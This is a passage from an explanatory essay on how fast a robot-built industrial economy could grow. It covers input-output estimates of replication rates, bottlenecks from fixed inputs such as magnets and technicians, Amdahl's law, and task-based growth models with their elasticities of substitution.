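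Binder solves the same kind of equation for the whole economy. A one-year delay for buildings lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.60, and a two-year delay lowers it to 0.49. The relevant delay is about half the construction time, since builders commit materials gradually. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, though most factories take one to two years. The table uses a delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment, so it corresponds to factories that take about a year to build.

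Consumption has the largest effect. Binder uses a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against consumption later. The planner chooses a growth rate of (g − ρ)/η, where *g* is the von Neumann rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The last row of the table fits a ρ of about 10 percent and an η of 1.5. If η were 1, the most common answer in a survey of economists, and ρ were low, the planner would reinvest nearly everything.

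However, a planner's preferences may be a poor guide to how much an economy will reinvest. If two countries start out equal, and one reinvests all its output at a growth rate of 0.80 while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the second's production after two years. Binder expects such competition to push reinvestment up. In Binder's essay, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months.

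### Estimates for other countries

Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 industrial countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Without Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are distorted, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, so the result is not unique to the United States.

An earlier calculation agrees with Binder's estimate less closely than it seems to. Vienneau, in the blog post *The Maximum Rate Of Growth Around The World*, used 2001 tables for more than 80 countries and regions, set wages to zero, and suggested reading the result as an economy in which robots make robots. The maximum growth rate was 107 percent a year for the United States, slightly more than doubling, and 54 percent for China. But the tables record only the goods that industries buy and use up, not the plant they own. The calculation also assumes that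 a round of production takes one year, with each year's output becoming the next year's input. If a round took six months, the same tables would give 107 percent growth every six months. Binder uses actual capital stocks, which removes this arbitrary choice and gives a much better estimate of how fast industry could copy itself.

### The fastest-growing mix

Maximum growth requires a very different economy from today's. The next table gives Binder's figures for the main industries, using the central cost estimates for robots and computing.

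| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The top six industries make up about a tenth of output today and would make up more than three-fifths in an economy that builds robots as fast as it can. Prices would change during the shift, so the exact shares are less informative than the direction of change. Robots would be a surprisingly small share of output, and most of the effort would go into buildings, machine tools and metal.

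The yearly doubling applies only after the economy has reached this mix. Machinery's share has to rise about 16-fold, so machinery output must double four more times than total output. The machine tools needed to make more machine tools are scarce at first, and houses and shops cannot substitute for them. In the two-good example, an economy with plenty of metal plants but few machine shops would have to put most of its new machines into machine shops before it could grow at 0.7.

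Binder models the shift with a simpler table of 71 industries. Electricity generation starts slowly because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand. It doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot output rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. In the short run, prices of physical goods rise as investors bid for machinery and construction workers. Underused factories also increase their output.

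Over a long enough period, the best way to expand a particular industry, such as housing, is to stay close to the path of maximum expansion for most of the way, rather than favour that industry from the beginning. *Von Neumann's growth model* describes the "turnpike theorems" that show this. The best path is like the route of a driver on a long trip who makes a detour to use a motorway.

The shift adds several years to any forecast. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, an eightfold expansion would take less than four years. If electricity takes four years to double the first time and two years the second, the same expansion takes at least seven. If use of a scarce input rises in line with electricity, a supply that can support an eightfold expansion would therefore last about twice as long as the steady growth rate implies. Inputs to machinery and robots could run short much sooner, because those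 industries have to grow the most.

### What the calculation assumes

These estimates assume full closure. Tarasova and Tarasov leave out imports and non-renewable resources when they derive the growth equation. Binder treats the United States as a closed economy, so its industries must make whatever they now import. The estimates also assume that robots and AI do every job in the loop, at the costs above. Doctors, lawyers and babysitters could remain human without affecting the growth rate, because they contribute little to making factories. The growth rate would be affected if robots could not replace electricians, although Binder thinks that workers released from other jobs could cover such gaps for a while.

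Binder also keeps the recipes fixed at their 2017 versions, which probably makes the estimate too low. Engineers designed today's methods around human workers and their wages, and Binder finds considerably faster growth when the methods can change. Fixed recipes also exclude substitutions that would get around a shortage, such as using motors whose magnets contain no rare earths.

A more serious problem for finding bottlenecks is that each row of a table combines many products. Within a row, a dollar's worth of one product counts the same as a dollar's worth of any other. Suppose a row for gears contains $99 of ordinary gears and $1 of the strain wave gears used in robot joints. Makers of ordinary gears can double their output every year, but makers of strain wave gears need four years to double theirs. After three years the row as a whole has grown 7.9-fold, almost as much as the 8-fold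 growth in ordinary gears. Output of strain wave gears has grown only 1.7-fold, and so has the number of robots that need them.

Binder's data are less detailed than the count of 398 industries suggests. The capital figures, which largely determine the growth rate, exist for only about 70 broad industries, so each detailed industry gets its group's figure. The robot industry's inputs are a weighted average of what makers of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment buy. This implies that a robot needs about as many precision gears as the average product of those four industries, even though it has many joints to drive.

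Coarser tables can also lower the estimate. With 45 industries, Binder's free-labour rate for the United States is 0.54 instead of 0.61, because each broad industry averages together parts that need little capital and parts that need a lot. Finer tables would correct this error in the average cost of making things, but they wouldn't necessarily show whether a particular part can be made fast enough.

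*Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2023) measures how much industry averages can hide. It uses records of nearly every supply link in Hungary, covering 243,399 firms and 1.1 million links. Even among electronics makers with more than 35 suppliers each, two firms on average bought only 34 percent of their inputs from the same industries. The paper also simulates disruptions that were the same size for each industry but hit different firms within it. Estimates based on industry-level data were wrong by up to 37 percent.

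The paper shows why with a small example in which one firm closes and its industry loses a quarter of its output. The industry table spreads the loss across two groups of customers, who lose 12.5 and 16.7 percent of their output. In the detailed network, only one group buys from the failed chain. Depending on which firm closed, either the first group loses 25 percent or the second loses 33 percent, and the other group loses nothing.

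Diem and colleagues studied sudden losses, which leave firms no time to find new suppliers. Over several years, a robot maker could help a second gear company get started, so the error in a growth forecast may be smaller. How much smaller depends on whether anyone else can learn to make the part, which input-output tables don't record.

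## Growth when one input cannot be reproduced

Binder's growth rates apply to a loop that makes everything it needs. For a loop that makes nearly everything, a useful starting point is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that gives the overall gain from speeding up most of a job while the rest stays as slow as before.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, argued that having many processors share one job would bring smaller gains than some computer designers expected. About 40 percent of the instructions in working programs managed data, which he called "housekeeping", and that share had barely changed in ten years. A specialised machine might halve it, but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping steps also seemed to have to run one after another, so extra processors could not speed them up. If housekeeping takes a fifth of the original running time, a computer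 that does everything else instantly is still only five times as fast. Amdahl put the upper limit at five to seven times.

The 1967 paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the formula that now carries Amdahl's name. If a share *s* of the work has to run in sequence and *N* processors divide up the rest, then:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With *s* at 5 percent, 100 processors finish the job about 17 times as fast as one processor, and 1,000 processors about 19.6 times as fast. The speedup stays below 20, which is 1/*s*, however many processors are added. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to people who work with AI agents. The agents correspond to the processors, and the sequential share is the part of a task that is new enough to need human thought.

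The ceiling of 1/*s* also applies to industry, where it gives Binder's 20-fold growth if people must still do one task in 20. The rest of the analogy is weaker. Amdahl's formula gives the time needed for a job of fixed size and contains no growth rate, so it cannot show how soon a loop will reach its ceiling. Most missing inputs in industry also differ from a sequential step, which must wait for an earlier one and cannot be split between processors. Two electricians can wire two factories at the same time, so training more electricians raises the limit.

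Gustafson's objection to Amdahl's formula matters most for growth. People who get a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem, and the sequential part, such as loading the program, takes about as long as before. At Sandia National Laboratories, Gustafson's team ran three programs with sequential shares of 0.4 to 0.8 percent on 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200 for such programs. When the team let the problems grow with the machine, it got speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

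For a replication loop, this means that an input can limit output only if the need for it grows with output. Suppose only people can write the software that controls a robot. They have to write it once for each design, however many robots run it, so this work may delay the first robot but doesn't limit how many can be built. Magnets can limit output because every permanent-magnet motor needs its own set, so doubling output doubles the demand for magnets.

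### A fixed supply of magnets

In the two-good economy of metal and machines, machine output *y* grew at 0.7 a year, for a doubling time of about one year. Suppose that each new machine also needs *b* magnets. The loop cannot make them, and outside suppliers deliver *M* magnets a year and never more. Nothing else can take a magnet's place, an assumption that economists call fixed proportions. Then:

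y ≤ M/b

The economy grows exactly as before until it needs all *M* magnets. If it starts by using a fraction *u* of the supply, it can grow by a factor of 1/*u*, or log₂(1/*u*) doublings, before reaching that limit.

| Share of the supply in use at the start (*u*) | Headroom (1/*u*) | Doublings before the limit | Years, if output doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
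| 20% | 5 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 20 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 100 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10.0 | 19.9 |

If output doubles every year, the third column also gives the number of years. Each tenfold increase in supply adds 3.3 doublings, so even a large error in an estimate of supply shifts the date of the limit by only a few years. For example, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that about a thousand times as much solar energy reaches the Earth as people use. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts the ratio above five thousand, a fivefold difference that adds 2.3 doublings.

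The formula counts the entire supply as available to the loop, so it holds only if other users give up their share. If makers of other machines kept half of all reducers, the headroom for robots would be 15 instead of 30, which allows one fewer doubling.

It also treats supply as a yearly flow, but a mineral deposit is a fixed total, which compounding growth uses up quickly. A reserve that would last 100 years at today's rate of use lasts about six years if use doubles every year, and a 1,000-year reserve lasts less than ten.

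When the two-good economy reaches its limit, machine output stops growing at once. Up to that point, the economy had used 10 percent of its new machines as parts and 20 percent as replacements, and had added the other 70 percent to its stock. It can keep adding machines, but they cannot raise machine output, because that would take more magnets. They could instead make metal for houses, or equipment for research into motors without magnets. If the economy keeps installing them, its stock rises over a decade or so toward 4.5 times its size at the limit (0.9/0.2), the level at which every new machine not used for parts replaces a worn-out one. A shortage of parts could therefore hold robot production flat for years while the number of robots at work still rises.

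A shortage of people to run the machines is more severe, because any additional machine would stand idle. In both cases, though, the loop can redirect the 70 percent of its machine output that it no longer needs for growth toward closing the gap.

### Growth after the limit

Once the loop is using the whole supply, output multiplied by the need per unit equals the supply (*yb* = *M*). Their growth rates must therefore satisfy:

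growth of output = growth of supply + rate at which the need per unit falls

If the supply of the input grows at 5 percent a year and engineers reduce the amount needed per unit of output at 10 percent a year, output grows at 15 percent a year and doubles every 4.6 years. This growth rate no longer depends on the loop's von Neumann rate of 0.7. Faster construction or cheaper robots would not raise output growth unless they helped to expand the supply of the input or reduce the need for it.

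To keep doubling every year on a fixed supply of an input, the loop must halve the amount it needs per unit every year. A machine that contains a kilogram of some scarce metal when the limit is reached could contain only 500 grams a year later and about one gram after ten years. Supply growth of 5 percent a year hardly helps, since the need per unit still has to fall by 47.5 percent a year instead of 50. A single improvement, however large, only delays the limit. Reducing the need by 90 percent allows 3.3 more doublings, and then growth stops again.

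Halving the amount of a physical ingredient used ten times in a row is usually implausible, so sustaining yearly doublings in a loop will probably require replacing the ingredient. For example, Ellery's motor, which has no permanent magnets, removes the limit on rare earths for good.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses economist Pascual Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck, which includes both ways past the limit. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without bound only when either the amount of the task also does or an additional unit of the task adds ever more output. In the two-good economy, an additional magnet allows 1/*b* more machines. This number grows without bound as *b* approaches zero, so output can too.

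*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives a similar rule for AI research with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of computers. Progress can accelerate indefinitely even though people always keep some of the tasks, provided their share shrinks fast enough. If AI work could not substitute for human work at all, the most research that *L* people could support would be *L* divided by the share of tasks that only people can do, which is the same as the headroom formula.

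The model's second condition is that AI systems must get more work out of each computer. A smaller human share of the work raises the limit on research, but reaching that limit still requires more labour. Similarly, a robot production loop that halves its need for magnets still has to build the additional machines.

Tadepalli estimates the return on shrinking the human share at 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and the return on efficiency at 1.07. The threshold for each is 1, and both exceed it in 49 percent of simulations. The estimate for the human share comes from software and research tasks, so it is weak evidence about how quickly robots could take over the last jobs in a mine or on a building site.

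During the Industrial Revolution, the economy became less dependent on land, a nearly fixed input. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research that attributes much of the period's growth to this shift. Wages rose more in the 60 years after about 1800 than in the previous 200. But the shift took generations, and a self-replication loop that doubles every year would need to reduce its dependence on a fixed input far more quickly.

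### Why 99.9 percent looks like 100 percent

The table shows output, as a multiple of its starting level, for four loops that have the same fixed workforce and could each double their output every year. The loops differ only in how much of their original labour robots have taken over. Any worker can move to a task that robots have not taken over.

| Labour automated | Year 5 | Year 7 | Year 10 | Year 11 | Year 20 |
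|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 32 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 32 | 128 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,048,576 |

For ten years, the loop at 99.9 percent is practically indistinguishable from the complete one, but by year 20 the complete loop is more than a thousand times as large. They diverge because the residual share determines when growth stops. Moving from 90 to 99 percent delays the stop by 3.3 years, as does moving from 99 to 99.9 percent, but growth continues indefinitely only if the residual share is zero.

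Karnofsky's worry that the last 1 percent could hold back the rest is therefore correct in the long run, but in this example output first grows a hundredfold. How much the limit matters depends on the purpose of the growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A loop already as large as today's industry could reach that level if it had room to grow 20-fold. Decades of continued growth would require much more room.

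All of this assumes that workers can change jobs. If the residual task is running a chip plant, every qualified technician is already busy, and nobody else can learn the job, then *u* starts at 100 percent. The loop has no headroom, even if it has automated 99.9 percent of its labour. Calculating the headroom requires both the closure figure and the amount of spare supply.

The limit is hard to see coming from figures on how much of the input has been used, and impossible to see from output figures alone. Boing Boing's *The bacteria-in-a-bottle thought experiment that explains why we're bad at seeing disaster* (2026) retells an illustration from a lecture by the physicist Albert Bartlett, in which bacteria double every minute and fill their bottle at noon. The bottle is only 3 percent full at 11:55 and half full at 11:59. Likewise, a loop that doubles every year has used only 3 percent of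 a fixed supply five years before the supply runs out.

In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, Bartlett applied the idea to oil. By 1972, the contiguous United States had produced about half of the 190 billion barrels it was ever expected to produce, so its cumulative production could double only once more. The arithmetic was right, but the recoverable supply turned out to be larger than expected. Hydraulic fracturing later opened up rock that had been too costly to exploit, and American oil production passed its 1970 peak in 2018. An estimate of headroom can likewise be too low if it treats today's supply as fixed.

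A less rigid model gives a similar result to the table. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* takes Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI and economic growth and permanently caps the share of tasks that AI can perform. With no cap, growth peaks at 85 percent a year and stays in double digits forever. With a cap of 99 percent, it peaks at 81 percent and drops out of double digits after 63 years. With a cap of 90 percent, it peaks at 60 percent and stays in double digits for 34 years. These figures depend on a model that is now old, so the comparison between caps is more useful than any single figure. Under a cap, growth slows gradually instead of stopping abruptly. Easier substitution between tasks tends to soften a limit in this way, although the economists Jones and Tonetti find that slowly improving tasks still constrain output when most others are automated.

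### Several fixed inputs at once

With several fixed inputs, the one with the least headroom binds first, and a surplus of the others does not help. If supplies are growing, however, a different input may bind first. An input with headroom *H*, whose supply grows at rate *m*, binds after ln(*H*)/(*g* − *m*) years, where *g* is the growth rate of the loop. The figures below are invented and describe a loop that doubles every year.

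| Input | Headroom today | Yearly growth of supply | Years until it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision gears | 20 | 30% | 7.0 |
| Technicians | 50 | None | 5.6 |
| Building land | 100 | None | 6.6 |

Gears have the least headroom today, but the loop runs short of technicians first. If robots learn the technicians' job, the loop can double once more before it runs out of land. If it then overcomes the land limit, it gains less than half a doubling before gears become scarce, and from then on it grows by 30 percent a year. A list of bottlenecks is therefore most useful when it gives the headroom for each, because removing the tightest one adds little output if others are close behind.

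Erdil and Besiroglu make rough global estimates of this kind. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they put the headroom for land at a factor of around 100, compared with around 1,000 for energy. Land would therefore limit growth about 3.3 doublings before energy did, and a better way to collect sunlight would not delay that limit. They accept that some resource must eventually stop growth, but think it unlikely that such limits would keep economic growth below 30 percent a year. Their conclusion covers only broad resources, and a particular part or skill may have much less headroom than land.

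### Prices and cheap inputs

While an input is plentiful, competition keeps its price close to its production cost. Once its supply can't grow any further, buyers have to outbid one another, and the price can rise until it equals most of the finished machine's value. Binder's $30,000 robot does about $263,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour. A firm that had every part of this robot except one $5 component could pay $100,000 for it and still make a profit within a year. The price would fall as robots became common and their labour cheaper, but it could stay far above $5.

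Trammell and Korinek find that when an economy has a fixed, essential input, that input's share of income approaches 100 percent as machinery accumulates. The share can be tiny until the limit is close, so the warning may come late. Buyers who see the shortage coming can stockpile parts, which raises the price earlier. A higher price helps relieve the limit by giving suppliers more reason to expand and engineers more reason to design machines that don't need the part.

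Before the limit is reached, therefore, an input's share of cost is a poor guide to whether output depends on it. Honda halved production at its Ontario plant in October 2025, when a dispute between the Netherlands and China disrupted supplies from the chipmaker Nexperia, according to Caixin Global's *China Netherlands Tussle Over Nexperia Threatens Global Auto Supply Chain* (2025). Nexperia had only 5 percent of the market for discrete automotive chips, which perform basic functions. Dealerfloor's *How cheap chips sparked a global automotive crisis* puts the value of such components at a few cents, while the broadcaster DW reports that some modern cars contain thousands of chips.

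The shortage was still disrupting production at the turn of the year, when Honda planned to close three factories in China for several days and suspend work at several sites in Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Honda to temporarily shut down factories in China and Japan*. These events show that a sudden shortage of a cheap part can stop a lot of production. They are weaker evidence about a limit that approaches over years, because manufacturers would have time to qualify another supplier or redesign the circuit.

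Hulten's theorem seems to contradict the Honda case. It holds that, in a competitive economy, a small change in one industry's productivity affects total productivity in proportion to that industry's sales. In EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021), the economist David Baqaee points out that American electricity producers and Walmart have about the same sales, each roughly 3 percent of the economy. By the theorem, small disruptions to either should do equal damage. Large disruptions probably wouldn't, because Walmart's share of spending would fall as shoppers went to other stores, while electricity's share would rise sharply as everyone competed for the remaining supply.

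The theorem fails for large changes because it relies on shares measured before the shock. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) find in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that allowing the shares to change almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. When inputs must be used in fixed proportions, the error can be much larger. Suppose that magnets make up 0.1 percent of the cost of machines, that the loop is already using the whole supply, and that half of the supply disappears. Multiplying the loss by the cost share gives a 0.05 percent fall in output, but machine output would fall by half.

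Binder expects mining to slow growth very little because it is only about 1 percent of output. If ore became ten times as expensive, total costs would rise by only about 9 percent. But this argument holds only if more ore can be mined at the higher price. Binder also argues that there are enough minerals in the ground for economies far larger than today's, and the case against a mining bottleneck depends more on that claim than on mining's small share of output.

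## Economic models in which unautomated tasks limit output

In the magnet example, nothing could replace a magnet, so the loop grew at full speed until it used the whole supply, then stopped growing. Real industries can usually make some substitutions for what is scarce. A builder who is short of electricians can order wall panels with the wiring already inside, and a factory that is short of inspectors can accept more scrap. Economic models of automation allow for such substitution, and how much they assume largely determines how much growth they predict from partial automation.

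### Tasks and the elasticity of substitution

In task-based growth models, output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one task can replace another. Suppose wiring becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to making panels. If the elasticity is 0.5, firms use about 5 percent less wiring relative to panels, so wiring takes a larger share of their spending. If the elasticity is 1, they use about 10 percent less and the shares stay the same. If it is above 1, spending shifts toward whatever has become relatively cheaper.

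When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, every task is essential, because no amount of the others can make up for its absence. An essential task that improves slowly is a *weak link*, which limits total output however cheap the other tasks become.

Spending on computers offers some evidence of weak links. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent in 2000 to 3.0 percent. An elasticity below one predicts this decline for an input that becomes very cheap. The late 1990s are an exception, because the share rose while computers were also getting cheaper.

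### The ceiling on output per worker

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, set out a model that gives the weak-link argument a precise form. Let *b* be the share of tasks that machines do and *s* the elasticity of substitution. The economy has *K* units of machinery, divided evenly among the automated tasks, and *L* workers, who all move to the remaining tasks. Each automated task then gets *K*/*b* units of machinery, and each remaining task gets *L*/(1 − *b*) workers. Leaving out general technical progress, output is:

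Y = [b(K/b)^r + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

If people did every task, output would be one unit per worker. Now suppose machinery becomes unlimited. When *s* is below one, *r* is negative, and a very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. The first term therefore vanishes, leaving:

Y = (1 − b)^(1/r) × L/(1 − b)

Combining the powers of (1 − *b*) gives the most that each worker can support:

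Y/L ≤ (1 − b)^(−1/(1 − s))

The table shows this ceiling as a multiple of output per worker before automation.

| Share of tasks automated | *s* near 0 | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 95% | 20 | 72 | 400 | 160,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 19,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The column for *s* near zero matches the headroom in the fixed-proportions case. Raising the elasticity from near zero to *s* multiplies the number of doublings by 1/(1 − *s*), so at 95 percent automation there are 4.3 doublings when *s* is near zero and 8.6 when it is 0.5.

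The 400-fold ceiling comes from two separate 20-fold gains. When all workers move to the last 5 percent of tasks, each of those tasks gets 20 times as many workers. The abundance of machine output then partly offsets the remaining shortage, which adds another factor of 20. At an elasticity of 0.3, this second factor is only 3.6.

Jones and Tonetti hold the output of the other tasks fixed when they work out the effect of unlimited automation, so they count only the second factor. Unlimited free software would then raise GDP by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. Unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise it by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3. These figures are correct if displaced office workers do no other work, but the gain would be larger if many of them became electricians and machinists.

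Output approaches the ceiling gradually. Unlike the loop that ran out of magnets, this economy slows long before it stops growing. At 95 percent automation and an elasticity of 0.5, 100 units of machinery per worker produce 87 units of output, 1,000 produce 294, and 10,000 produce 386. With full automation, the same 10,000 units of machinery would produce 10,000 units of output.

### Elasticities of one and above

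When the elasticity is exactly one, output has no ceiling. Apart from a constant, the formula becomes Y = K^b × L^(1 − b), so at 95 percent automation each doubling of machinery multiplies output by 2^0.95, or 1.93. Returns therefore diminish very slowly. The two-good economy of metal and machines grew at 0.7 a year. If 5 percent of its tasks needed a fixed workforce and the elasticity were one, it would still be growing at 0.44 a year after ten doublings of its machinery.

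When the elasticity is above one, people are useful but not essential. With an elasticity of 2 and 95 percent automation, output per machine settles at 95 percent of its level under full automation, so the loop could grow forever at nearly full speed. Depending on the elasticity, the same 5 percent gap can therefore stop growth after about four doublings, slow it slightly, or hardly matter.

Aghion and colleagues give a historical reason to doubt that the elasticity is one. If it were, the spread of automation should have raised both the growth rate and the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, but both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. With an elasticity below one, automation still raises the owners' share, but falling prices for what the machines produce push it back down.

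Direct estimates are also mostly below one, but they vary too much to be of much use here. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average in a review they cite. They also cite newer work that finds 0.4 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a different review, which gives a range of 0.45 to 0.87. At 95 percent automation, an estimate of 0.45 gives a ceiling of about 230, and 0.87 gives one of about 10 billion.

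All of these studies measure how easily machinery as a whole replaces labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti argue that this overstates how easily one task replaces another, because some of the measured substitution comes from firms switching a task from people to machines. The data also come from economies in which machinery per worker grew far less than a thousandfold. A loop that doubles ten times grows about a thousandfold, so applying the estimates to it relies heavily on the formula holding outside the range of the data.

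### What Jones and Tonetti project

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti need to know how fast machines take over tasks. Official statistics don't record this, so they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each of several industries and estimate how automated each task was in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". The tool estimated that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, with machines taking over roughly 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

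Jones and Tonetti combine these figures with data on output and income and find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would have been lost even with the same improvements in machines, because faster machines add little to a firm's output when its other tasks are still done by hand.

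These results depend heavily on the measured rate of automation. If ChatGPT's figure is twice the true one, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The task lists also omit tasks that did not exist in 1950, although new machinery often creates work, such as repairing robots.

An automation rate of 2 percent a year is very low for a self-replicating economy. If machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling on output per worker rises at about that rate divided by (1 − *s*), where *s* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, automating 2 percent a year raises the ceiling by about 3 percent a year. For the ceiling to double every year, machines would have to take over 38 percent of the remaining tasks each year, or 29 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. An economy that starts far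 below the ceiling could grow that fast for a while without such rapid automation, but not indefinitely.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, part of each year's output pays for research, which improves machines much more than it improves people. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. The extra output pays for more research, which leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti simulate two speeds of machine improvement, each with three possible outcomes: machines eventually do every task, people keep a share of tasks that shrinks toward zero, or people keep about 3 percent of tasks forever.

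If machines improve as they have across private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13 percent higher than it would be without any acceleration. The paths to the three endings are practically indistinguishable for 75 years.

In the fast case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must keep doing some essential tasks. If they must, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) likewise concludes that growth can speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

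According to the blog Bayesian Investor, a later draft uses an elasticity of 0.2 and calls its fastest scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere". In that scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, a rate that would double the economy about every five and a half years.

The choice of elasticity affects predictions for the distant future more than those for the next few decades. The draft uses 0.3 and puts income in 2060 at 13 percent above trend. An earlier set of slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), used 0.5 and put it at 19 percent. In the middle long-run scenario, where the human share shrinks toward zero, predicted growth eventually explodes with an elasticity of 0.5 but levels off at 19 percent a year with 0.3.

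Growth in this model is slow partly because of weak links and partly because the model fixes investment at a fifth of output. Its economy starts with capital worth two and a half years of output, so investment initially adds 8 percent a year to the capital stock while 5 percent of the stock wears out, leaving net growth of 3 percent. Binder's loop reinvests almost everything, so some of the gap between the two forecasts comes from different assumptions about saving rather than from the elasticity.

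### Which tasks have to be automated

Models of the whole economy add together the output of all sectors, from kindergartens to steel mills. In *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, Ray and Mookherjee (2021) ask when automation alone can keep income per person growing without any new technology. They assume that machines could do every task at some price, though firms may find people cheaper. Growth then requires enough saving and a *self-replication condition*, which is that robot production becomes fully automated if machinery becomes cheap enough relative to the tasks done with it.

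The condition keeps robots cheap even when wages rise. Suppose a $30,000 robot includes $1,000 of human labour that nothing can replace. As machinery accumulates, workers become relatively scarce and their wages rise. If wages rise a hundredfold while the cost of the machine-made parts stays the same, the labour in each robot costs $100,000 and the robot costs $129,000. If robots and machinery can do that work too, the cost of machinery sets an upper limit on the price of a robot, however high wages go.

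Ray and Mookherjee note that growth doesn't require every kind of robot to meet the condition. It is enough if one type of capital good in an essential sector meets it, along with all the robots needed directly or indirectly to make that good. This requires automating much less than the whole economy, but still an entire supply chain.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work, which is not essential for growth. Restrepo assumes that AI can do any valuable work given enough computing power. As computing expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Output then grows with the supply of computing.

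This result depends on the assumption that AI can eventually do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* instead assumes that some essential physical tasks cannot be automated with any amount of computing. If physical and cognitive work contribute equally to output and the elasticity of substitution between them is one, 20 percent annual growth in computing produces only 10 percent growth in output, as long as the workforce and its productivity stay the same. With a lower elasticity, output would eventually stop growing.

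Similarly, Binder's loop can keep doubling while doctors and babysitters are still human, because replication does not depend on their work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay human for decades are comforting a dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sports, negotiating a delicate business deal and rewiring a renovated building. A replication loop needs electrical work and perhaps negotiation, but not the other three.

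This makes the weak-link argument much narrower, but it still applies to work inside the loop. Substitution may be even harder there, since people can eat at home when restaurants become expensive, but a chip plant can't skip a step. The relevant figure is therefore the share of tasks automated within the loop, and figures for the whole economy are a poor guide to it.

### Physical output and GDP

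Binder's forecasts are also hard to compare with those of Jones and Tonetti because Binder counts physical output and does not convert it to GDP. Binder avoids the conversion because an industrial explosion would transform the prices that GDP depends on. Machine-made goods would become extremely cheap, and human services would become expensive relative to them.

The output of manufactured goods can grow much faster than GDP. Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on personal services, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two. Robots double the output of goods every year, while the output of services stays constant. Real GDP, counting only these purchases, grows by 33 percent in the first year, 11 percent in the third and 0.1 percent in the tenth. After ten years, the output of goods is 1,024 times its initial level, but GDP has not quite doubled.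 Goods have become so cheap that people spend only about 0.1 percent of their money on them.

Each measure suits a different question. A government estimating how many drones a rival could build needs to measure physical output, which Binder also considers the better guide to material abundance and human employment. Estimating how much better off people will feel requires something closer to GDP. In this example, all the goods go to consumers. A loop that reinvested nearly everything would raise GDP more, because new factories and robots count as investment, though their falling prices would limit the increase.

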